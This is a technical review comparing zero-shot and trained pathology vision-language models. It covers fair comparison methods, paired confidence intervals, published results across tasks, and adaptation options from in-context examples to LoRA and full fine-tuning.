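A laboratory cannot tell from a model's zero-shot score how much accuracy it would gain by training on the task. In published comparisons, the gain ranges from almost nothing to more than 60 points, and on one task the unadapted model scores higher. Part of this variation reflects real differences between tasks and models, and the rest comes from comparisons that favoured either the zero-shot or the trained model.

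### What makes a comparison fair

To measure what training adds, a laboratory should use the same image encoder in the zero-shot and trained systems. Otherwise, the gap also reflects differences between the encoders. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, trained the same simple classifier on the output of four encoders. The three that had learned from images and text all did better than Prov-GigaPath, which had learned from images alone. Comparing zero-shot CONCH with a classifier trained on Prov-GigaPath would therefore make the gain from training look too small. A laboratory choosing between two finished products can compare them as they are, but that comparison won't show whether training is worth the effort.

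The zero-shot model and the fine-tuned system also need to be tested on the same cases. CONCH's zero-shot score for lung cancer subtypes was 90.7% in one study and 83.3% in another, which used different slides and settings. A fine-tuned system tested on different cases could score about seven points higher or lower for these reasons alone.

The training and test sets should share no patients or hospitals. A hospital's stains and scanner give its slides a typical look, which a classifier can learn to recognise. Suppose hospital A supplies 80 adenocarcinomas and 20 squamous cell carcinomas, while hospital B supplies 20 and 80. A classifier that recognised only the hospital would be right on 80% of new slides from A and B in the same mix, but on only about half of a balanced set from other hospitals. A zero-shot model isn't trained on these labels, so it cannot learn this shortcut, and the overlap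 inflates only the trained classifier's score. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting their slides into five groups that shared no patients or contributing hospitals.

Overlap between the test slides and the encoder's original training data is harder to rule out. It can raise both the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores, and it probably raises the zero-shot score more if the encoder saw the slides together with their reports.

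The zero-shot model needs to be set up as carefully as the trained one. GPT-5's accuracy on cancer type rose from 15.1% to 39.5% when researchers showed it larger patches in a single request, so a comparison using the earlier setup would have overstated the gap by 24 percentage points. Tuning the prompts on the test slides makes the gap look smaller than it is. The simplest solution is to choose the prompts, magnification and pooling on the same slides that train the classifier, so that both systems have access to the same labels.

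The choice of pooling method can reverse whether a zero-shot model or a trained classifier scores higher. In Zhang and colleagues' study, zero-shot CONCH with top-K pooling scored higher than the trained classifier, which used an average over all patches. CONCH lost this lead when both used the average.

Sometimes the trained system is set up with too little care. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2026) compared the two approaches on lung cancer subtypes with the same encoder. Zero-shot use reached a balanced accuracy of 83.0% on the validation slides. Classifiers trained on four slides per class from random starting weights scored between 33.0% and 65.8%. Two of the four methods of drawing those weights scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a poor set-up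 and not just a shortage of slides. When the classifier started instead from the text vectors used in zero-shot classification, it scored 85.4%. On the separate test slides, its lead over zero-shot use was only 0.3 points with four slides per class and 2.6 points with 16.

The gap also needs its own confidence interval. Because both systems read the same slides, the interval depends on the slides where only one of them is right. If only the trained system is right on b slides, only the zero-shot system is right on c slides, and there are N slides in all, then:

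gap = (b − c) / N

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

Suppose N is 300, b is 24 and c is 12. The gap is then 4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 7.9. The trained system might have been right on 90% of the slides and the zero-shot system on 86%. Someone who treated these as scores on two separate sets of slides would get an interval from −1.2 to 9.2 and might conclude that there was no gap. The formula applies to plain accuracy. For balanced accuracy, the laboratory can bootstrap the gap, as long as it scores both systems on the same slides in every draw.

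### MedGemma on colorectal tissue

The largest gap is in the *MedGemma Technical Report*. Google tested the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma on sorting small patches of colorectal tissue into nine types, including fat, mucus, muscle and tumour. Its weighted F1 was 32.8 before fine-tuning and 94.5 after. The best published score Google found for comparison was 97.3, for the image-only model Virchow.

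To fine-tune MedGemma, the developers gave it each patch with a multiple-choice question and trained it to produce the right option. They updated all of its weights in one pass through roughly 90,000 labelled patches. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a held-out tenth of the training data.

The comparison uses the same model on both sides, and the developers list the collection as data that MedGemma had not seen during development. They give no confidence interval, but chance can't explain a gap of 62 points. The zero-shot score is the weaker part of the comparison. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) shows that a medical model's score on these same tissue types depends on the format in which it has to answer. Contrastive models also do far better on colorectal tissue without training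 on the task. CONCH reached a balanced accuracy of 79.1% and ALICE 91.0%. Those scores are not directly comparable with a weighted F1, but they suggest that most of the 62 points reflect how badly MedGemma answers this question unadapted, rather than a general limit of zero-shot use.

The fine-tuned score may also overstate how well the system would perform at a new hospital. The training patches come from only 86 slides at two institutions, and researchers usually test on 7,180 patches from one other site. All the patches have standardised colours, which removes much of the variation a new hospital would bring.

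*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a similar contrast on the same collection. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma identified 40.6% of 10,004 patches correctly, while ResNet-18, a small image network trained on the task, identified 99.7% correctly from images only 64 pixels wide. This comparison breaks two of the rules: the networks differ, and the test patches are a held-out tenth of the training collection. The collection has more than 1,000 patches per slide, so the small network had almost certainly trained on other patches from the same slides. MedGemma's confidence interval, 39.7% to 41.6%, is also too narrow because it was calculated as if the 10,004 patches, which come from a few dozen slides, were independent.

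The results by tissue type are more useful to a laboratory than either average. MedGemma's F1 was 0.75 on empty background and 0.67 on lymphocytes, but 0.39 on tumour. It was practically zero on mucus, normal mucosa and the connective tissue around the tumour, so a laboratory could not use the model to measure that connective tissue.

Google has since released a newer version of MedGemma. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a 47% gain in macro F1 on whole slides over the first version, so a laboratory should repeat the test on the new version, without fine-tuning, before relying on the 2025 figure.

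### CONCH on lung and kidney cancer

Zhang and colleagues found almost no gap in their own test, which used 930 slides of lung cancer with two subtypes and 718 slides of kidney cancer with three. Both methods used CONCH features, averaged over each slide in the same way. The zero-shot method classified each slide by its similarity to the prompts, while the trained method fitted a linear probe to the features. The balanced accuracies differed by 0.020 for lung and 0.019 for kidney, and neither difference was statistically significant.

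A non-significant difference does not rule out a modest gap. If both accuracies were around 90%, a confidence interval that ignored the pairing would extend about 2.7 points either side of the lung result, and a paired interval would probably be narrower. Given this study, a large gap is therefore very unlikely, but one of three or four points remains plausible.

The trained model was also about as simple as possible, a linear probe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attention-based multiple-instance learning, which learns how much weight to give each patch. A complete trained system might therefore show a gap that the linear probe did not.

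All the slides came from TCGA, a public archive, and each contained a cancer named in the prompts. The result applies to telling common subtypes apart on well-known slides. It provides no evidence about finding small tumours, or about slides from a hospital that uses unusual stains.

Google's developers made a similar comparison with MedSigLIP, a contrastive model that also serves as MedGemma's image encoder. They used the same 5,000 patches per task for both methods and measured performance by area under the ROC curve (AUC).

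| Task (number of classes) | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive breast cancer (3) | 0.933 | 0.930 |
| Nuclear abnormality in breast cancer (3) | 0.721 | 0.727 |
| Tubule formation in breast cancer (3) | 0.780 | 0.790 |
| Cervical dysplasia (3) | 0.889 | 0.864 |
| Prostate cancer, needle biopsies (4) | 0.892 | 0.886 |
| Prostate cancer, removed prostates (4) | 0.896 | 0.887 |
| Cancer type in TCGA (10) | 0.922 | 0.970 |
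| Tissue type (16) | 0.930 | 0.972 |
| Average | 0.870 | 0.878 |

The probe was clearly ahead only on the two tasks with many classes. But a gap may not show up in the AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks cases. In a two-class task, if a prompt adds 0.02 to one class's similarity on every slide, the AUC stays the same, but a large share of the answers can change. A trained classifier easily corrects such an offset. A laboratory should therefore compare the accuracy of the two systems' final answers at the cut-offs it would use.

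### Why training adds 62 points in one test and 2 in another

The MedGemma and CONCH results don't contradict each other, because the two tests differed in almost every way. CONCH's prompts already work as a linear classifier, so a linear probe can only adjust weights that are roughly right. MedGemma has to pass its encoder's output through a language model to choose an option, and it can lose information in the process. MedSigLIP's good scores suggest that much of the loss occurs there, although Google did not test MedSigLIP on the nine colorectal types.

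The amount of training differed even more. Google updated every weight in MedGemma using tens of thousands of labelled patches, while Zhang and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained a small classifier on its output from several hundred slides. Full fine-tuning can change an encoder so that it represents new distinctions, which training a classifier on a frozen encoder can't do.

The colorectal test also scored each patch separately, which is harsher than scoring whole slides. A model that misreads a third of the patches on a slide can still get the subtype right, because averaging over thousands of patches cancels many of the errors.

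A linear probe on the chat model's encoder can show which explanation applies, as it can for a contrastive model's prompts. If the probe performs well, the laboratory may not need to fine-tune the whole model.

### Predicting mutations

A small gap between the zero-shot and fine-tuned systems is encouraging only if the zero-shot score is high. In published tests of predicting gene mutations from routine slides, the gap is small because the fine-tuned systems also do poorly.

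In *PathFLIP*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 combinations of gene and cancer on 444 cases from CPTAC, a public collection that links tumours to genetic data. PathFLIP is also the name of their vision-language model, which is built on CONCH's patch features. For the zero-shot test, they used prompts such as "a histopathology image with a PIK3CA gene mutation". They then trained small classifiers on the same encoders, using 5%, 10% or 30% of the cases. The table gives the average AUC, where guessing would score 0.5.

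| Encoder | Zero-shot | Trained on 5% | Trained on 10% | Trained on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 0.580 | 0.596 | 0.662 | 0.631 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.604 | 0.591 | 0.612 | 0.606 |
| PathFLIP | 0.663 | 0.650 | 0.680 | 0.690 |

Training changed Prov-GigaPath's score by 0.013 at most, and CONCH did worse with 30% of the cases than with 10%. There are too few cases to interpret such changes. Each cancer has about 110, and most genes have six to ten unmutated tumours for every mutated one. With 12 mutated cases and 98 others, an AUC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the 95% interval for a single gene would run from roughly 0.47 to 0.83. Averaging over 12 combinations narrows the interval, but the test cases also changed from column to column, because Liu and colleagues tested each classifier on the cases they had not used to train it.

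More training data did not make predictions on this task accurate. Xu, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data*, introduced Prov-GigaPath and fine-tuned its slide-level network to predict five mutations in lung adenocarcinoma. They used one slide per patient, so no patient appeared in both training and test data. The average AUC was 0.626. If the scores for mutated and unmutated tumours followed bell curves of equal width, a screen set to catch 90% of the mutated tumours would also flag about 80% of the others, so most patients would still need a molecular test.

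The difference between 0.604 and 0.626 does not measure the gain from fine-tuning, because the genes and patients differ and because Liu and colleagues averaged Prov-GigaPath's patch vectors instead of using its slide-level network. Xu and colleagues also ran a zero-shot test on six genes, in which their model beat other vision-language models. They had first trained it on 17,383 pairs of slides and pathology reports, and they think its advantage may come partly from information about mutations in those reports. Although the model had no labelled examples in the usual sense, some reports may have included the mutation status of similar tumours.

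Xu and colleagues suggest that a routine slide may not contain enough information to predict certain mutations, in which case neither prompts nor labels would help. The limit differs by gene, and EAGLE, a model fine-tuned to predict EGFR mutations in lung cancer, has reached a silent trial on live cases.

### What trained systems achieve in report writing

The best evidence on drafting reports concerns trained systems only. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes REG 2025, a competition in which 24 teams submitted systems that write a short pathology report from a whole slide. The teams trained their systems on 8,494 slides with standardised reports, covering seven organs. The organisers tested the systems on 2,000 slides from other patients, including 500 from a German hospital that had supplied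 no training data. No unadapted chat model took part, so the results show how well trained systems can perform but not how much of that performance is due to training.

The score runs from 0 to 1. Overlap in clinical keywords counts for 40%, similarity of meaning as judged by a language model for 30%, and shared wording for 30%. The winning team, ICGI, had a final score of 0.840. In the second round, which included the German slides, its keyword overlap was 0.808. A system would get about the same overlap if its report and the reference each had ten keywords and shared nine.

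The systems still performed well at the new hospital. Their average score was higher on the German slides than on the Asian ones in the same round, though this may only be because the German cases were more uniform.

The errors matter more than the averages:

- **Amounts:** In one prostate biopsy, tumour filled 5% of the tissue. Three systems got the cancer type and grade right but put the tumour volume at 80%.
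- **Missed cancer:** Four other systems reported no tumour in the same biopsy.
- **Overcalled diagnoses:** Systems commonly called atypical ductal hyperplasia of the breast DCIS, an error that pathologists also make.
- **Lost uncertainty:** Where the reference report left a diagnosis open, such as "non-small cell carcinoma, favor adenosquamous carcinoma", systems tended to commit to one definite type.
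- **Rare tumours:** Most systems called a melanoma in the stomach chronic gastritis, although one identified it correctly.

The competition score barely reflected some of these errors. The three reports that gave 80% instead of 5% scored about 0.975, and the four that missed the cancer still scored about 0.4. A laboratory that chose a system by this score could get well-written reports with dangerous mistakes.

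Routine work would also be harder than the test, because the organisers removed 15.4% of the collection, consisting of poor scans and cases on which experts could not agree. Overcalling and false certainty do the most harm in those cases. Lee and colleagues attribute the invented amounts to the way language models generate plausible words, and they found that systems did better if they handled the report as separate fields, such as organ, diagnosis and grade. A pathologist would still need to check every line of the reports from even the best systems.

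### Finding tissue on unusual stains

An unadapted model can also beat trained software. Before any analysis, a program has to separate the tissue on a slide from the empty glass, and existing tools learned to do this mostly on slides with the usual hematoxylin and eosin (H&E) stain. In *Vision-Language Models as Zero-Annotation Oracles in Histopathology*, Jain, Buzzanca and colleagues (2026) tested such tools on 75 slides from kidney transplants, a third each stained with H&E, Jones silver and Elastica van Gieson (EVG).

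They compared the tools with Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose chat model with no special training in pathology. The model first draws boxes around the tissue on a thumbnail, and a simple program removes areas with the colour of the background. The model then labels each remaining patch as tissue or background. The score is the Dice coefficient, which compares the set of patches that the system marks as tissue, A, with the set that people marked, B:

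Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A perfect match scores 1, and two sets with nothing in common score 0.

| Stain (25 slides each) | Qwen3-VL 8B, unadapted | GrandQC, trained | HEST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones silver | 0.858 | 0.775 | 0.743 |
| EVG | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.793 |
| H&E | 0.843 | 0.870 | 0.807 |

Qwen3-VL's lead on EVG is statistically significant (p < 0.001). On Jones silver, its average score was 0.083 higher, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.542). GrandQC's scores on that stain varied widely, so it may have failed badly on a few slides and done about as well as Qwen3-VL on the rest. GrandQC was ahead on H&E, the stain it was mainly trained on.

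Jain and colleagues think the unadapted model did well because the task, telling tissue from glass, is not diagnostic. It depends on colour, texture and regular structure, which a model can learn from ordinary photographs. The result therefore gives no reason to expect the same model to recognise a disease on a Jones silver slide.

GrandQC and HEST had mostly learned from a different stain, so the comparison also isn't evidence against training in general. When the researchers trained a small network on Qwen3-VL's labels for their slides, it slightly outperformed Qwen3-VL on held-out data (F1 of 0.884 against 0.877) and ran about 100 times faster. A laboratory could use Qwen3-VL to label its slides once, then run the small network every day.

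On 264 deliberately difficult slides from another country, Qwen3-VL's Dice score fell to 0.784. It still found 96% of the tissue on average, but about 30% of what it marked was background. Including background is safer than missing tissue, because missed tissue never reaches the later analysis.

### The comparisons side by side

"Trained" covers everything from a linear probe to full fine-tuning.

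| Task and model | Zero-shot score | Trained score | Test data | Was the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue types, MedGemma 4B | Weighted F1 32.8 | 94.5 | Public colorectal patches with standardised colours | Mostly: same model, but a weak zero-shot side and no interval |
| Colorectal tissue types, MedGemma 27B and ResNet-18 | Accuracy 40.6% | 99.7% | 10,004 patches | No: different networks, and training patches almost certainly from the same slides |
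| Lung cancer subtypes, CONCH | Balanced accuracy within 0.020 of the trained score | Linear probe | 930 TCGA slides | Yes, but only for averaged patches |
| Kidney cancer subtypes, CONCH | Balanced accuracy within 0.019 of the trained score | Linear probe | 718 TCGA slides | Yes, but only for averaged patches |
| Eight patch-level tasks, MedSigLIP | Average AUC 0.870 | 0.878 | 5,000 patches per task | Mostly: same encoder and patches, but AUC can hide wrong answers |
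| Twelve mutation tasks, Prov-GigaPath | Average AUC 0.604 | 0.606 with 30% of cases | 444 CPTAC cases | No: different test cases, and too few mutated tumours |
| Twelve mutation tasks, PathFLIP | Average AUC 0.663 | 0.690 with 30% of cases | 444 CPTAC cases | No: same problems |
| Report writing, REG 2025 winner | Not tested | 0.840 | 2,000 slides, 500 from a new hospital | No comparison possible |
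| Tissue or background on Jones silver | Dice 0.858 | 0.775 | 25 slides | Partly: same slides, but tools trained mostly on another stain |
| Tissue or background on EVG | Dice 0.853 | 0.793 | 25 slides | Partly: same problem |
| Tissue or background on H&E | Dice 0.843 | 0.870 | 25 slides | Mostly: same slides and a familiar stain, but different models |

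## Choosing how much adaptation to do

A laboratory has to divide its labelled slides between training and testing, because a model can't be tested fairly on slides it was trained on. More adaptation usually leaves fewer slides for testing whether it worked. It makes sense to start with the least adaptation and stop at the first option that is accurate enough for the intended use.

### Labelled examples in the prompt

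The cheapest option for a chat model is to put a few labelled images in the prompt before the image it has to classify. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the laboratory needs no special hardware if the model runs online.

Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*, tried this in late 2023 with GPT-4V, an early version of GPT that could read images. The tasks included finding breast cancer metastases in image patches of lymph node (PatchCamelyon) and telling two kinds of colorectal polyp apart (MHIST). The table gives accuracy on 60 test images per task, where guessing would score 50%.

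| Examples per class | PatchCamelyon, random examples | PatchCamelyon, most similar examples | MHIST, random examples | MHIST, most similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 61.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 69.4% | 81.7% | 66.7% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 88.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |

On PatchCamelyon, the gain came from fewer false alarms. Without examples, GPT-4V flagged every tumour patch but also 80% of the normal ones. With the ten most similar examples per class, it flagged 20% of the normal patches and still found 29 of the 30 tumour patches.

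The best results needed far more than ten labels per class, because an image-only encoder called Phikon searched a large labelled collection for each test image's closest matches in each class. A laboratory with only 20 labelled images would have no such collection, so the random columns are a better guide to the results it could expect.

Ferber and colleagues also trained four ordinary image networks on the same images GPT-4V was given. GPT-4V beat the best of them by 3.3 percentage points on MHIST and 6.6 on PatchCamelyon, but these gaps amount to two and four images out of 60, which chance could explain. Phikon alone is a stronger baseline. A program that used it to find the most similar labelled images and took a vote among their labels scored about 93% on MHIST without a chat model. A laboratory that has the encoder and the labelled collection may not need the chat model.

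The prompt also grows with the number of classes. Five examples for each of eight colorectal tissue types came to 40 images per question, and ten for each of 30 brain tumour types would come to 300. Even with the 40 images, GPT-4V scored 18 to 19 points below the best results from the pathology encoders. Newer chat models may use examples better, so a laboratory that wants to try this should repeat the comparison on the model it would use.

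### Captions in place of labels

A contrastive model can learn more about a task without anyone labelling images for it. Qiu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Effortless Vision-Language Model Specialization in Histopathology without Annotation*, searched 232,039 public image-caption pairs for captions that mentioned the right organ or subject. They found 5,437 pairs for breast, 5,224 for colorectal polyps and 10,749 for prostate. When they also required a class name, such as "invasive", they found 896, 806 and 154 pairs, respectively. They then resumed the model's original contrastive training on these pairs, a step called continued pretraining.

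The narrower search worked well for QuiltNet, raising its weighted kappa on Gleason patterns from 0.02 to 0.50 with no more than 154 pairs. CONCH gained more from the broader search, perhaps because QuiltNet, unlike CONCH, had already been trained on the collection.

The improvement is large, but QuiltNet started from a very low score. Lu and colleagues had reported 0.690 for CONCH on the same patches with no adaptation, so switching to CONCH would have helped more than adapting QuiltNet. On the polyp images, 200 caption pairs improved QuiltNet about as much as the prompt that Qiu and colleagues learned from 32 labelled images.

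Training on more pairs did not always help. On the Gleason task, scores could fall once training reached the pairs whose captions matched their images poorly. A laboratory without labelled slides cannot tell when scores start to fall. The method also depends on existing captions, and a rare tumour may have hardly any. Where captions name the disease, they act as rough labels, so the result is not strictly zero-shot.

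### A small classifier on a frozen encoder

Once a laboratory has some labels, it can keep the image encoder frozen and train only a small classifier on top. This takes little computing, because the encoder processes each slide only once and the classifier trains on the stored vectors.

With very few labels, the classifier's starting weights matter a great deal. In the lung cancer test described earlier, Meseguer and colleagues found that a classifier with random starting weights, trained on four slides per class, did much worse than zero-shot use, while one that started from the text vectors did slightly better. With sixteen slides per class, classifiers with random starting weights still scored only 45.8% to 82.4%, compared with 83.0% for zero-shot use and 87.5% for the classifier that started from the text vectors.

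The part that combines the patches also has to be small. After training on four slides per class, an attention network with 0.39 million weights scored 84.2% on the test slides, while TransMIL, with 2.14 million, scored 61.9%, even though both started from the text vectors.

Tasks with many classes leave more room for improvement than this two-way one. He, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping*, kept both encoders frozen but trained the prompt. Their method, PathPT, replaces the words around each class name with 32 adjustable vectors and adds a small network that combines each patch with its surroundings. To turn slide labels into patch labels, PathPT classifies every patch with the unadapted model and keeps only the answers that are "normal" or match the slide's diagnosis.

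With the KEEP model and ten slides per class, PathPT raised balanced accuracy on 30 brain tumour types from 40.8% to 67.9%. On five ovarian cancer subtypes, the best zero-shot score was 66.0% and the best PathPT score was 82.0%. All of this ran on one consumer graphics card.

PathPT depends on the quality of those first patch labels. On the brain tumours, the versions built on PLIP, MUSK and CONCH did worse than ordinary multiple-instance learning, which He and colleagues attribute to poor zero-shot predictions on single patches. A laboratory should check such labels by eye on a few slides before training on them.

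### Low-rank adapters

If a frozen encoder misses the distinction that matters, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can change the encoder's behaviour at modest cost. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, multiplied by a scaling factor γ:

h = Wx + γBAx

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Training therefore adjusts r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank r of 16, that is 65,536 instead of about 4.2 million. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. *A Clinical-grade Universal Foundation Model for Intraoperative Pathology* (2025) describes adapting Virchow2 to frozen sections, the quickly prepared slides that pathologists read during surgery, by training 2 million weights, or 0.3%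 of the total.

*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with linear probes on telling dividing cells from look-alikes. On one type of dog skin tumour, LoRA raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.85 to 0.88 for Virchow2 and from 0.84 to 0.88 for H-optimus-0, another image-only encoder. With a tenth of the labels (several thousand cells), the adapted models scored almost as well as they did with all of them.

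The difference was much larger on tumour types that the training data did not include. Linear probes on the pathology encoders fell to between 0.61 and 0.66, while the three best LoRA models scored between 0.85 and 0.88. Some of that lead may have arisen because Ammeling and colleagues varied the colours, sharpness and orientation of the training images for LoRA but not for the probes. Such variation usually improves a model's performance on unfamiliar slides.

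LoRA was also less predictable than probing. Repeated runs of a probe gave almost identical scores, but for some encoders the LoRA scores had a standard deviation of about 0.09 or more, which suggests that a run occasionally failed. A laboratory using LoRA should train several times and choose the run that scores best on slides kept for tuning. Ammeling and colleagues needed only one consumer GPU.

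LoRA is one of several methods that train a small set of added weights. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Pathology Foundation Models*, found this kind of tuning efficient and effective across datasets for the same task. *Benchmarking Parameter Efficient Adaptation of Vision Language Models on Pathology* extends the comparison to neurofibrillary tangles, the protein clumps inside nerve cells that are characteristic of Alzheimer's disease. Adapted general-purpose models performed about as well as adapted pathology models when trained on all the data, but worse when labels were few, partly because of mismatched terminology. An adapted CONCH focused on the tangle in images that contained one but did less well on images with several, so a laboratory that wants tangle counts would have to test counting separately.

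### What four to eight labels per class can do

*From Classification to Cross-Modal Understanding* (Guo, Saluja and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods of sorting glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, into five subtypes. The table shows CONCH's average accuracy over ten runs. "Adapter modules" are small extra layers placed between frozen ones.

| Labelled images per subtype | Classifier only | LoRA | Adapter modules | Upper layers retrained |
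|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 5.4% | 19.7% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 43.2% | 11.2% | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 16 | 62.4% | 51.5% | 68.2% | 68.6% |
| 32 | 65.8% | 65.7% | 76.1% | 78.4% |

Unadapted, CONCH did far worse than guessing, so even 20 labelled images in total made a large difference. This is the opposite of the lung result, where zero-shot use was already good and four labels per class added almost nothing. **The zero-shot score is therefore a better guide to what a few labels will bring than the number of labels.**

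LoRA's failure with four labels seems to come from the set-up more than from a general limit of the method. Accuracy barely moved from its starting value, which suggests that training hardly changed the model, and LoRA on the general-purpose CLIP reached 43.7% with the same number of labels. The best base model also depended on the number of labels. With the upper layers retrained, PLIP beat CONCH at four labels per subtype (57.5% to 50.3%) but lost clearly at 32 (59.0% to 78.4%).

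Training only the classifier gave CONCH its highest area under the ROC curve at every number of labels, even though its accuracy was lower. The resulting model ranked the images well, but its cut-offs between subtypes were in the wrong places. A laboratory might recover some of that accuracy by adjusting the cut-offs on a separate set of labelled images.

None of these models was ready for use. With 32 labels, the best one had an F1 of only 0.50, so it was probably still getting the less common subtypes wrong. The tissue came from just eight kidney operations. The models still had the most trouble with subtypes that are hard to tell apart in practice, such as ischemic and partly scarred glomeruli.

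### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A common training program stores four numbers for each weight (the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages), which take 16 bytes at standard precision. A model with 4 billion weights therefore needs about 64 gigabytes of memory before it processes any images, which is more than a consumer GPU has. Full fine-tuning also needs many labels. Google used roughly 90,000 labelled patches to achieve MedGemma's large improvement on colorectal tissue.

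Small networks take much less computation to train in full, and larger models may not outperform them. *Assessing CNNs and LoRA-Fine-Tuned Vision–Language Models* (Zhaksylyk, Abdikenov and colleagues, 2026) compared older convolutional networks with two small general-purpose chat models, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, on separating benign from malignant tissue in 7,909 images from 82 patients.

| Model | What they trained | Accuracy across four magnifications |
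|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | All 21.8 million weights | 97.0% to 98.8% |
| SmolVLM | Classifier only | 82.9% to 88.8% |
| SmolVLM | LoRA | 94.5% at its best |
| Qwen2-VL | Classifier only | 80.4% to 85.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | LoRA | 85.9% to 87.4% |

The comparison favours ResNet34 because Zhaksylyk and colleagues applied LoRA only to the language part of each chat model. They left the image encoders unchanged, so training did not alter how either model encodes tissue images. The result is still relevant to a laboratory with a single yes-or-no task and thousands of labelled images, which may need only a small network trained in full.

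ResNet34 and SmolVLM were both highly accurate on the familiar collection, but on 400 images from another collection, ResNet34's accuracy fell to 78.3% and SmolVLM's to 72.2%.

Larger networks can do worse when a laboratory trains all their weights. In the study of dividing cells, a fully trained ResNet50 reached an area under the curve of 0.87 and beat every linear probe. Three vision transformers, a newer type of image network, scored 0.82, 0.79 and 0.78, and the largest scored lowest. All four networks had first been trained on everyday photographs.

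Further training can also make a model worse at tasks it could already do. Venkatesh, Liu and colleagues, in *Novel Finetuning Strategies for Adapting Biomedical Vision Language Models*, describe models that get worse on the kinds of images they learned earlier after fine-tuning on new ones. They reduced the problem by training a separate LoRA adapter for each organ and merging the adapters. A laboratory that uses one model for several tasks should retest it on all of them after every update.

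Whole slides add another difficulty, because the slide's label does not identify which patches matter. *Single GPU Task Adaptation of Pathology Foundation Models* (Kumar and Vanderbilt, 2025) describes a way to update the encoder from slide-level labels on one GPU. The method uses the encoder's own attention to weight the patches and trains the encoder and the slide-level classifier with separate updates.

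### A general-purpose model that questions a trained reader

A laboratory can also leave a large chat model unchanged and train a small pathology model for it to query. *One state, many questions* (Ge and Qiu, November 2026) describes such a system, Opsis. Virchow2 first encodes the patches of a slide. For questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the slide contains dead tissue, a network with 10 million weights then gives a probability for each answer. The chat model selects the questions and combines the results. To decide whether a tumour is high-grade and has invaded vessels, it can query the network about grade and invasion separately.

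One study compared three ways for a chat model to get information about a slide, using 189 questions about 29 breast cancer slides. It tested GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 with the second and third methods, but only two of them with the first.

| How the chat model learned about the slide | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| It read a written description | 50% to 63% |
| It looked at a thumbnail and six patches | 58% to 66% |
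| It questioned Opsis | 78% to 79% |
| No model: always giving the most common answer | 67% |

The models that looked at the slide saw only six patches, each about a quarter of a millimetre across. These covered 0.4 square millimetres in total, compared with 16 for the 20 large patches that worked well for GPT-5. Letting two of the models choose their own views did not help, and they scored 59% and 61%. In this part of the study, the models also usually saw each slide's public archive code, which a model could in principle have seen in training.

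Ge and Qiu hid that code in a larger test. On 995 combined questions that Opsis had not been trained on, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76% with Opsis and 69% by looking at the images without it. Classifiers trained on each combined question scored 78%. The approach therefore comes close to the accuracy of task-specific training without needing labels for every new combination. The chat model may add little, though, since a fixed rule did as well as Claude on the four kinds of combined question where Ge and Qiu could write one.

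Opsis's reader needs thousands of labels, so Opsis is not a zero-shot system. The labels took little effort to collect, because a language model extracted eight findings from 8,138 existing pathology reports. Reports on lung and bladder cancer often left out the findings that Opsis had to learn. On slides of those cancers, fixed rules applied to Opsis's answers scored 53% and 58%, while always giving the most common answer scored 60% and 75%. Adding a chat model changed Opsis's scores by no more than four points. Opsis suits a laboratory that wants many report fields filled in and has years of detailed reports to train on, but a single classifier is simpler for a laboratory that needs only one diagnosis.

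### Plans for 50, 500 and 5,000 labelled slides

Suppose a laboratory wants to tell four tumour types apart. Type A makes up 60% of its slides, B 30%, C 8% and D 2%. Each slide comes from a different patient and has one label for the whole slide.

| Labelled slides | Where to start | Training | Tuning | Testing | Type D slides in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Zero-shot, with every setting fixed in advance | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
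| 500 | Small classifier on a frozen encoder, started from the text vectors | 240 | 60 | 200 | 4 |
| 5,000 | The same classifier, then an adapted encoder if it falls short | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 30 |

A laboratory with 50 slides should keep all of them for testing. If the model gets 85% right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 75% to 95%, and using some of the slides for training would widen it. A test this small also could not reliably detect a gain of a few points from training.

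Training is worth trying if the zero-shot score is close to guessing, as it was for the glomeruli. The laboratory can then train on 40 slides and test on the other ten, and do this five times so that every slide is tested once. Type D has to be left out because it has only one slide, which can't be used for both training and testing. The result would show whether the method is promising, but the laboratory would need new slides to test the final model.

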